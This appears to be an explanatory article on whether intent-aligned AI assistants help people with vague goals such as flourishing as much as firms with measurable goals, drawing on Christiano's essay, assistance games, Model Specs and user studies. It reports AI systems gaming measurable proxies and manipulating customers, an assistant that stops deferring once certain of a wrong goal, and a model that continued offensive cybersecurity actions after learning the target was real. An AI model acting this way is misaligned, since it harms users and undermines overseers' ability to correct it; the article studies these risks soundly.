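# Whether intent-aligned AI assistants can serve vague goals as well as measurable ones

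## What is the dispute about vague and measurable goals?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. If it succeeds, AI assistants would sincerely try to do what their users want. Some users have goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing a firm's revenue, while others have vague goals, such as living well or becoming wiser. Researchers disagree about whether these assistants would serve both groups equally well or be more useful to people with measurable goals.

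A principal is the person, firm, government or group whose wishes an AI serves. Suppose one principal, a firm, tells its assistant to raise revenue, and another, a person, tells an identical assistant, "help me flourish." Both assistants obey. At the end of each quarter, the firm knows exactly how much its revenue has changed and can use that to decide whether to correct or replace its assistant. The person has only a sense of whether life is going better, and little way to tell what part the assistant played. The dispute is over whether this difference matters if both assistants are trying equally hard.

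Companies already seek customers with measurable goals and customers with vague ones, and Meta seeks both. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said the company's automated advertising is heading towards a system in which a business states its objective and what it will pay, connects its bank account, and Meta delivers "as many results as we can". Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promises individuals an AI that helps them grow into the people they aspire to be. Zuckerberg returned to the idea in an August 2026 essay about an agent that works around the clock for its user and, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported, helps people sleep, train and bake. These are Meta's ambitions for its own products, not evidence of how well either works. An advertiser's goal comes with a unit for measuring success, but the goal of becoming a better version of oneself does not.

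"Equally well" can also refer to either absolute or relative gains. A person might gain a great deal from an assistant and still lose influence relative to firms whose assistants improve faster and whose profits buy more of them. The absolute gain may be all that matters to someone who wants only a good private life. But a society that wants to become wiser and act on what it learns also has to care about its share of influence, because others will be shaping the future at the same time.

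### What an intent-aligned assistant is

Both sides of the dispute rely on a definition that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2018, under which an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This is usually called intent alignment, and it concerns only the AI's motive. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible but may still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or guess wrongly about the employer's tastes. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Learning everything about the employer would make it a better assistant but wouldn't make it more aligned.

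The same motive leads an aligned assistant to find out what the principal wants. If it is unsure about the fruit, it will decide whether to ask by considering how much the choice matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying a question would be. It can get that decision wrong too.

This definition is narrow and leaves the whole dispute open. It sets no minimum level of ability, so an assistant could be sincere, brilliant at marketing and mediocre at helping anyone live well, and still count as fully aligned with both of its principals. It also leaves the phrase "what the person wants" undefined. Christiano thought that phrase even more problematic than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Interpreting the phrase is a modest problem when the person wants to meet a revenue target, but it may be most of the difficulty when the person wants to flourish.

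### Three ways for a goal to be vague

People call a goal "vague" when it is hard to state, hard to check, or not yet decided. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Health is an example of a goal that is hard to state. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) imagines a user who asks an AI about health and means "vitality and joy", whereas a cruder system would try to maximise lifespan. Such a person may have known for years what they want, and may be able to tell on any given morning whether they have it, but they can't describe it fully enough for somebody else to work from.

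Preventing crime is easy to state as a goal, and almost everyone wants it, but it is hard to tell whether it has been achieved. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime rates and police activity, and that influences officers' promotion and pay. Officers responded by under-reporting and misclassifying crimes. In New York, reported crime in one year was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

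Other goals are still undecided. A couple wondering whether to have a child can state both options in a sentence, and anyone will later be able to check which one they took. But no description of their present wishes, however detailed, contains the answer, because they have not made up their minds.

The distinction matters because an assistant would need different skills in each case. A good question may draw out a goal that the principal cannot put into words, but asking the police chief what "less crime" means will not reveal how much crime went unreported. Asking the undecided couple what they want may influence their answer as well as reveal it. The request to flourish involves all three problems: the person struggles to say what flourishing is, could not easily tell whether a given year's changes had brought it closer, and has probably not decided between several versions of a good life.

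### Where the worry comes from

The best-known version of the worry that AI will favour measurable goals appears in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on how AI could go badly without a sudden coup by a malicious machine. Part I, "You get what you measure", opens with an election example in which someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. Two powerful methods are available to them. They can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods depend on a result that arrives soon and is easy to measure.

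Now suppose somebody wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error cannot do this, because the outcome won't be known for years. Bob's confidence at the end of the conversation proves little, since skilful persuasion would also leave him confident. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice leads to good judgement. Data still help, but the helper needs that understanding to interpret them.

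Christiano gave other similar pairs: raising a person's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, lowering reported crime versus preventing crime, and making someone richer on paper versus increasing their real control over resources. The easier goal in each pair is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. The warning in the pair about wealth applies to firms as well as people. Revenue is one of the most measurable goals, but a firm wants it for the sake of something else.

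The argument then moves from the election to society as a whole. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than vague ones, and institutions already favour them. Machine learning, which improves a system using data and feedback, widens the gap because it can test an enormous number of strategies and repeat those that score well. People try to direct it towards vague goals by using measurable proxies, such as profit for value to consumers and fewer complaints for public safety. At first they notice when a proxy goes wrong and fix it. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out the fixes by reasoning, so the fixes also come to depend on trial and error, judged by another easy measure. Eventually corporations profit by manipulating customers, and police forces create a false sense of security. Many people get richer along the way, so there may be no single moment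 when everyone agrees that something is wrong. Clarke later examined how this situation could become permanent.

Christiano presents these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". In comments beneath the essay, Christiano gives a median expectation that people will solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so Part I describes a future that Christiano thought less likely than the alternative. On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future some 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

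The researcher Tobias Baumann questioned the central claim in those comments. Baumann pointed out that people in organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and asked why powerful AI should make matters worse. Difficulty with hard-to-measure goals looked to Baumann like a limitation of current machine learning, which general intelligence should be able to overcome. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the essay described what was most likely to go wrong given technologies that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", and that an advantage at easy-to-measure goals was "not a general or necessary feature of AI". Christiano added that, in a real sense, getting past the limitation required solving alignment.

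That parenthesis can support either side. On one reading, anyone who has built an assistant that really tries to help Bob think has already overcome the bias towards measurable goals, so solving the alignment problem also removes the worry of Part I. On the other, the bias is a separate obstacle, and an assistant could have the right motive long before it was equally skilled at both kinds of task. The definition of intent alignment permits the second reading, since it requires no particular skill.

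### What is left of the worry if alignment succeeds

Early versions of the optimistic answer appeared in the same discussion. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected that even Part I would be solved by default, because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term effects of AI, thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would promptly use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse existing harms such as Facebook's maximisation of clicks. In both replies, obedient AI helps people repair bad proxies and so counters the drift that Part I describes.

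Other comments suggested that intent alignment might not be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked whether Part I was a forecast or a description of current events, since the retreat to whatever a short feedback loop can measure was under way before machine learning made it worse. If that is right, part of the pressure comes from institutions, and making the machines obedient does not remove it. Clarke worried in a footnote that the events of Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but left the question for another time. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has described an AI that tries to do what people want but is better at serving some of their values than others.

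More recently, Edelman and colleagues have argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can produce bad outcomes. In their example, a social media user wants meaningful connection, which the platform measures as daily active users, advertisers as ad impressions, and financial markets as quarterly revenue. Every system involved could be doing exactly what its operator asked. The researchers find a similar narrowing in education, where political pressure focuses on standardised test scores and people never clearly state their shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to the economy, culture and the state, arguing that where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively and move the results further from what people prefer.

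These arguments apply only partly to the two principals. The systems in the social media example work for the platform, and the user has no agent. A person with a loyal assistant might be able to bypass the platform's measure of connection and arrange to see some friends. The example shows how a vague goal can lose out when its owner has no AI, or a weaker one than the platform has. The dispute is over whether it would still lose out if everyone had an equally loyal assistant.

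### The two positions

The optimistic position, which answers the worry and can therefore go by the name of the reply, has four premises:

1. An intent-aligned assistant is trying to serve what its principal really wants, and will not settle for the literal wording of a request or a convenient number.
2. A capable assistant can find out what that is. It can ask clarifying questions, use common sense and draw on what it knows of the person, and if the person has not decided, it can help them think.
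3. Once it knows the aim, it can pursue it about as ably as it would pursue a metric.
4. Principals who are still making up their minds need not fall behind in the meantime, because their assistants can gather money and other flexible means as fast as a rival's can.

If all four hold, an assistant helps a person who asks for help flourishing as much as it helps a firm that asks for revenue, so neither gains an advantage over the other from the kind of goal it has.

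The counter-view accepts the first premise. It holds that measurable targets keep an advantage by at least one of three routes:

1. *Capability.* Developers improve AI fastest at tasks where an automatic check can score the result, so assistants become more skilled at measurable work than at vague work, however sincere they are.
2. *Contracts.* Firms, governments and funders prefer to pay for what they can verify. Money and authority therefore go to measurable targets even if assistants are equally skilled at both.
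3. *Competition.* Principals who pursue measurable targets grow faster and have more to reinvest, so their share of resources rises whatever anyone intends.

If any one of these routes gives a large and lasting advantage, people who choose measurable targets will gain ground even though every AI obeys. The reply needs all of its premises, so it is easier to attack. But the counter-view has to show that the advantage would be large and would last even as the assistants on the losing side worked to close the gap.

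## What would a good assistant do with a vague request?

Almost every request leaves something out, including the measurable ones. A firm that tells its assistant to raise revenue doesn't add that it would rather not lie to customers, sign contracts it cannot fulfil, or increase sales by cutting prices until it makes no profit. A good assistant would work this out for itself. The reply to the worry about vague goals is that an assistant that can fill in what "raise revenue" leaves unsaid should also be able to make a start on "help me flourish", which leaves much more unsaid but calls for the same kind of work.

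### "Help me flourish", step by step

Suppose that Ruth, a nurse, types those three words to an assistant that can read her calendar and remembers their earlier conversations. The assistant first considers what it knows about her. Her calendar shows night shifts in most weeks and hardly an evening with friends since spring. In March she asked about retraining as a teacher and then dropped the subject, and last month she left her choir. The assistant also knows what people usually mean by the phrase, and that few are asking for the longest possible life or a higher score on a well-being questionnaire.

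The assistant then forms several hypotheses about what Ruth means. She may be lonely, or she may have had enough of nursing. She may also be so tired that everything looks worse than it is, and after a month of proper sleep she would no longer want to change anything else. Leaving the choir is consistent with all three. An assistant with a shallow grasp of language can go wrong here because it will often miss that a sentence has a second meaning and confidently answer the first.

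Next the assistant looks for something that would help whichever hypothesis is true. Ruth needs sleep and free evenings in every case, so she and the assistant don't have to define flourishing before it drafts a message to her manager or looks for colleagues willing to swap shifts.

What Ruth should do about her job depends on which hypothesis is right. Retraining would cost her a lot of income and would help only if nursing is the trouble, so the assistant asks about her work. A concrete question works best, because Ruth may struggle to describe her idea of a good life but can probably say which days of the past year she would like more of, and whether she spent them at work.

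If her answer leaves doubt, the assistant suggests something she can undo, such as spending a few days of leave helping in a classroom before she resigns, or rejoining the choir for one term. After some weeks, the assistant asks how it went and looks for signs she might not mention, such as two cancelled rehearsals. If the classroom bored her, the assistant loses confidence in that hypothesis and considers others, including some it hadn't thought of at the start.

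None of these steps requires a number to maximise. Architects, for example, already work this way. A client who wants "a house that feels like ours" can't specify it, but sketches, questions and revisions often produce one. The procedure works better for a goal that is hard to put into words than for one that is hard to check. If Ruth wants a life she will be glad of at seventy, her report after one month is weak evidence, and the assistant has little else to go on.

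### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a mathematical game, now called an assistance game, in which this kind of learning helps. A human and a robot act in a shared world, and both receive the same reward at each step, R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state of the world, h is the human's action, r is the robot's action, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might have.

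The robot gets a higher payoff when it knows more about θ, and because their payoffs are identical, the human does too. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, without anyone having to program either behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this shared incentive as a key property of the game.

An assistant can learn from what a person does as well as from her answers to questions. Say Ruth's assistant has narrowed its hypotheses to two, with a probability of 0.6 that she wants company and 0.4 that she wants new work. A friend invites her to a concert and she declines. Suppose a person who wanted company would decline 20 percent of such invitations, and a person who wanted new work would decline 50 percent. Multiplying each hypothesis's probability by its rate of declining gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for company and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for new work. The probability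 that she wants company is now 0.12 divided by the total of 0.32, or 0.375. The assistant now considers new work more likely, without having asked her anything.

That inference is only as accurate as the two percentages. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on games in which the human and the robot take turns, points out that how the robot updates its beliefs depends on the human's entire policy, meaning what the human would have done under each possible goal. If Ruth turns down every invitation before a night shift, the assistant learns almost nothing when she refuses one. The human's best action also depends on what the robot currently believes. If Ruth realises that her assistant has stopped thinking of her as lonely, she may accept an invitation she would otherwise have skipped, just to correct that belief.

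Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to let Ruth stop it. If a plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance of doing harm worth −10, going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the assistant describes the plan first and Ruth reliably vetoes it in the harmful case, the average rises to 6, because the harmful case now yields 0. Her veto is valuable because she knows something the assistant doesn't. Once the assistant is certain the plan is good, it gains nothing by letting her object. This is fine if the certainty is justified, but if the assistant's initial range of possible goals left out Ruth's, it could become certain of a wrong goal and stop deferring to her while still trying to help.

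The assistance game is the best theoretical support for the reply, because the payoff depends on θ, not on a proxy for it. A robot that played the game perfectly would treat a revenue figure as evidence about θ, and would not favour it over Ruth's remarks just because it was a number. But the game assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes. These assumptions fit the firm better than Ruth, who may not know what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the search for the best pair of strategies to a standard problem in which one decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state of the world. Such problems quickly become too large to solve exactly, so developers have to train real assistants by other means.

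A society that asks an assistant to make it wiser poses a further difficulty because its members want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to one robot serving many humans. Impossibility theorems about voting and collective choice apply to this version, which suggests that people may have reason to misrepresent what they want. A resident who would be fairly content with better schools might pretend to care only about a museum, hoping to pull the assistant's compromise toward it.

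Fickinger and colleagues analysed a case in which people first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. A person who demonstrates a false preference has to put up with a worse option in the meantime, and the researchers explored how far this discourages pretending. For the same reason, a society's assistant might give more weight to meetings that people sacrifice their evenings to attend than to a survey that requires no such sacrifice.

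### What a question is worth

Questions take time and can irritate people, so a good assistant won't ask about everything. Suppose Ruth's two readings have their original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the right plan is worth 10 to her, the wrong plan is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the assistant acts at once on the likelier reading, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it asks, and Ruth's answer is certain to be right, the result is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

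Ruth may be wrong about what would suit her, though. If her answer points to the right plan with probability a, asking and following her answer is worth 10a − 1, which beats the 6 from guessing only if a is greater than 0.7. At 0.9, asking leaves her 2 better off. At 0.65, her answer is still better than the assistant's own guess, but not by enough to make up for the 1 lost by asking. Below 0.6, the assistant would do better to ignore her answer.

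The threshold moves with the circumstances:

| Situation | Acting at once | Asking first | The question pays if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 6 | 10a − 1 | 0.70 |
| The likelier reading has probability 0.9 | 9 | 10a − 1 | never (a perfect answer only breaks even) |
| The right plan is worth 100 | 60 | 100a − 1 | 0.61 |
| The wrong plan does harm worth −10 | 2 | 20a − 11 | 0.65 |

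Even an uncertain answer can be worth having when the stakes are high. The assistant should ask Ruth about leaving her job, but it should probably word a shift-swap request without asking her first.

The same arithmetic applies to the other steps of the procedure. Suppose extra sleep and free evenings would be worth 7 to Ruth on either reading. Arranging them beats an immediate gamble worth 6, and it beats asking unless a is above 0.8. The assistant can still ask later. A trial can help when a question cannot, because people often can't say in advance whether they would like something but can say so easily once they have tried it. If Ruth's answer has only a 0.65 chance of being right, asking is worth 5.5, less than acting at once. If a few days in a classroom would raise her chance of choosing correctly to 0.9, but the effort subtracts 2, twice as much as a question does, the trial is worth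 9 − 2 = 7.

By the same calculation, the firm could come out ahead. If its manager answers correctly 95 percent of the time and Ruth 75 percent, the assistant should question both. Its questions are worth 8.5 to the firm and 6.5 to Ruth, though its motive and skill are the same in both cases. The percentages are invented, but any lasting difference in how well principals can answer will favour the one who answers better. The reply holds in full only if assistants can shrink that difference or learn enough by other means to make up for it.

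### Whether greater intelligence closes the gap

Human beings are the obvious evidence for Baumann's view that general intelligence should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals. A parent raising a kind child has no score to go by, and relies on understanding what kindness is and how children learn it. An AI with the same understanding could reason from it too. It might also need to ask Ruth fewer questions, because a better model of people would let it start from a more accurate guess than 0.6.

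Two other suggestions in the comments on Christiano's essay would make measurement less crude. One commenter proposed that human values may be complicated combinations of easily measured goals with a rich model of the world. If so, an elaborate enough set of proxies could represent what people care about. The commenter was unsure of this, and added that the representation might still break down as systems grew. The other suggestion was to try many measurements and keep whichever generalises best. An assistant could track Ruth's sleep, her evenings with friends and her own weekly verdict, and see which of them continued to make sense as her life changed. But to tell which generalises best, somebody has to know in at least a few cases whether her life improved. Ruth can supply some of those cases, but a society trying to become wiser might have to wait decades for them.

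In the worked example, Shah's hope that AI would also improve human reasoning means raising *a*. An assistant could help Ruth give a better answer next time by reminding her of what she wrote in March, describing how other nurses fared after retraining, and pointing out that two things she wants can't both happen this year.

People still need some way to tell good help from bad. Shulman hoped that people would use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI. This met the objection that such systems might aim at the wrong thing, and that the plan was most plausible if they produced solutions people could check. Ruth may feel clear about her future after a long conversation, but that proves as little as Bob's confidence did in Christiano's election example. The reply does have an advantage over Christiano's original scenario, because an intent-aligned assistant is trying to improve Ruth's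 judgement, not to manipulate her. But it can still steer her by accident, through its choice of examples or a mistake about teaching, and they may never find out.

### How developers tell models to read requests

Developers already write instructions for cases like Ruth's. OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it released a new version organised around five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the update because models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls one of the five, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach and describes it as "understanding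 and helping people pursue what matters to them".

Much of the procedure set out for Ruth has a counterpart in OpenAI's updated Model Spec. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model should adjust to what it knows about a user, but should not generalise too far from it, override the details of a request or reveal private information. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one case from the spec. If a user has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, the model must leave the pregnancy out. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to cover all the readings if it can, and to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative if it needs to. The model should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

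The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), illustrated the danger with an assistant that hears "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It told the assistant to work out which actions depended most on its assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Asking Ruth about her job rather than the wording of a message follows the same principle. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

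A model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in situations its user failed to anticipate. But the October text also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which OpenAI considers paternalistic, or worse. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it and help them think, but it may not treat its forecast of their eventual view "as a decision the user has already made".

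On this point OpenAI asks for more deference than the assistance game would produce. A robot in the game acts on its best estimate of θ, so if it became confident enough that Ruth would be happier teaching, it would have no reason to wait for her to decide. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant may tell Ruth what it expects but must leave the choice to her. This protects her from an overconfident assistant, but she gets help only as fast as she can make up her mind. A firm with a settled revenue target seldom faces that delay.

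Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why, emphasises character and virtue. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference by cutting back material on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI had classed this material as style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The contrast matters most for vague requests, because no list of rules will cover every meaning of "flourish", and good character might guide a model in cases the rules don't cover. OpenAI defended written defaults in the 2025 version, arguing that a model could in theory derive many answers from higher-level principles, but that doing so on the fly is impractical and makes its behaviour harder to predict.

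The assistance game has only one human whose wishes count, but a commercial assistant has to weigh the wishes of several parties. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers building on its models give instructions within them, and users rank below developers. If Ruth uses the model through another company's wellness app, the app's instructions generally override hers when they conflict. OpenAI does promise, under a principle called "No other objectives", to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. That promise is directly relevant to the social media platform that measures meaningful connection by counting daily users.

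Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its examples, so they teach a model little about difficult cases such as a request to flourish. The text also describes only intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance in OpenAI's own text-only tests.

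## How well do today's assistants handle vague requests?

Ruth's imaginary assistant asked about her work before suggesting that she leave it. Few assistants available in early 2025 would have asked first, and most would have answered "help me flourish" with a page of tips. Newer models ask far more often. Researchers have also begun to study whether people's lives or businesses improve after they take an assistant's advice, and those results are less encouraging.

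### Whether assistants ask

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that help people keep control of their own lives, including asking clarifying questions. For that behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages in the style of real users, each missing a crucial piece of information, and another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for each fault, including four if its questions missed the most important unknown.

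The models averaged 24.2 percent of the available points. Twelve of the older models scored under 10 percent and almost never asked questions. The four newest, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81 percent. The scores measure the quality of the replies, not how often the models asked questions.

The habit of asking could also be fragile. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 percent, long before its rivals came close, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the message, even a word limit. A good assistant that was told to be brief would still ask a question, though it might ask a shorter one.

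Every message in this test lacked something important, so the test rewards clarifying questions and cannot detect a model that asks too many. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer a useful first attempt.

Two of the other behaviours matter just as much for a request like Ruth's. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. The models averaged 39.2 percent. They typically expressed some hesitation, then recommended a course of action anyway.

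In another test, the user cared strongly about something unusual, such as palindromes, and had to weigh it against a conventional benefit, such as money. The models averaged 42.1 percent. Anthropic's models supported users best across the six behaviours overall but did worst on this one, at 25.1 percent, because they tended to steer the user towards the conventional benefit. People's ideas of a good life often look odd to others, so an assistant could ask Ruth the right question and still talk her out of her answer.

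### What a wrong guess costs

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when a user explains a task bit by bit. They split the complete instructions for each of 600 tasks into fragments. In one task, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages, at most one fact per message.

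The tasks also included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each version, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance fell from 90 percent with complete instructions to 65 percent with fragments. Averaging the proportional loss for each model and task gives a steeper fall of 39 percent.

Most of the decline came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16 percent worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. A model would guess at a missing detail, produce a full answer too early and then keep building on that answer after the user had supplied the correct one. Models that reason at length before replying did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

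Reminding the models of what the user had said recovered part of the loss. Laban and Hayashi tried this with two OpenAI models on four of the six kinds of task:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original instructions | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the fragments in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One fragment per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One fragment per message, repeating all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
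| One fragment per message, then a final message restating everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second row shows that splitting and rewording the instructions did little harm in itself. The models struggled because the information arrived over several messages. The final restatement helped most, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last.

All of these tasks had answers that the researchers could score, so the weakness affects measurable goals too. A firm can often avoid it by writing a complete brief, but Ruth can't, because she needs the conversation to work out what to put in the brief. In a smaller experiment with the same two models, spreading the information over just two messages caused the problem. Conversations with real people may go worse, since the simulated user always had every necessary fact and stayed on the subject. The models date from early 2025 or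 before, so the size of the loss may have changed.

### Why training favours an answer over a question

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. The rating usually covers a single reply. A clarifying question contains no plan, essay or code, so it looks unhelpful beside a complete answer. If that answer rests on a wrong guess, the user finds out in later messages, which don't affect the rating. After many such comparisons, the model learns to answer at once, even if the developer never intended to discourage questions.

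Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model on the later course of the conversation instead. For each possible reply, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few more messages. The reply then earns the average score of the conversations it leads to:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, f is one possible continuation, and g is the user's goal. R* is the score for the whole conversation, and E is the average over continuations. The score rises with task success and with a judge's rating of how engaging the exchange was, and falls as the conversation gets longer.

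In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, choosing without asking to convert the text to lower case and delete common words. The other asks what the user needs. A judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate code. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained no code. When the researchers scored the conversation two or three messages later, the reply that asked a question scored much higher, because the user's answer had led to working code.

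Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this way on coding tasks, then tested it on both clear and ambiguous questions about written passages. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent before the training and 15 percent for GPT-4o. It also did so on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from about 10 percent. The model had learned that asking can be worthwhile but was still poor at judging when.

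In a further study, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Those who used the retrained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied than those who used the original and spent 10.4 percent less time. Instructing the original model to ask more questions worked less well, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

Developers can therefore train assistants to ask when a request is vague. But this method requires a way to recognise success. The simulated user had a fixed goal from the start, and the success score came from comparing the result with a reference solution, such as a published article or the right answer to a maths problem. There is no reference solution for Ruth's life, so developers would have to rely on the judge's opinion of the conversation alone, and a judge can rate a conversation highly even when it gives Ruth bad advice.

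Looking only a few messages ahead may also be too short-sighted. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how warm each version was and how much it tried to befriend the user. At the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Training on first impressions would have relied on ratings that overstated how much people would like the friendlier assistant a month later.

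Some developers, including Anthropic, already directly train their assistants to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that Claude had failed to ask for some of what it needed. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

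An assistant can also continue when it should stop and check. In an assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions even after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use.

### Whether personal advice improves people's lives

People who bring an assistant a personal problem usually follow its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 British adults. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, led the trial. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had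 discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 percent of the control group, whose conversations also produced suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice.

The conversations made no lasting difference to how participants felt. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back where they had started. Participants who followed the advice did feel better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so those who followed it may just have been more ready to change something.

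All participants talked to an AI, so the trial cannot show how either kind of conversation compares with having none. It also tested only a single session, whereas Ruth's assistant would have checked back and adjusted its advice.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested something closer to that. They gave students at three American colleges six weeks' access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot checks on the user's mood and recommends activities such as keeping a journal, walking in nature or paying someone a compliment. The trial had 486 participants, with the control group on a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation (a modest effect), and a stronger sense of belonging. Their scores for flourishing, which cover meaning, engagement and relationships, stayed level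 while the control group's slipped slightly. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change measurably.

This result is the most favourable to the reply, but it has two weaknesses. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, and those who used the app may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

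The app also had an easier task than Ruth's assistant. Its designers had already decided, from research on well-being, what flourishing involves and which activities promote it. The chatbot adapted those activities to each student and did not have to work out what a good life meant to them. If this works, it shows that experts can turn a vague goal into useful general advice. Such advice may be enough for many people, who mostly need sleep and friends.

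More conversation alone does not seem to help. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had four weeks of daily sessions with an AI to 1,506 others who had talked to it only once. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health, although they had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. The daily group nevertheless grew sadder about parting from the AI over the month, while feeling less understood by it. Cachia and colleagues suspect that their app worked partly because it sent students to do things with other people.

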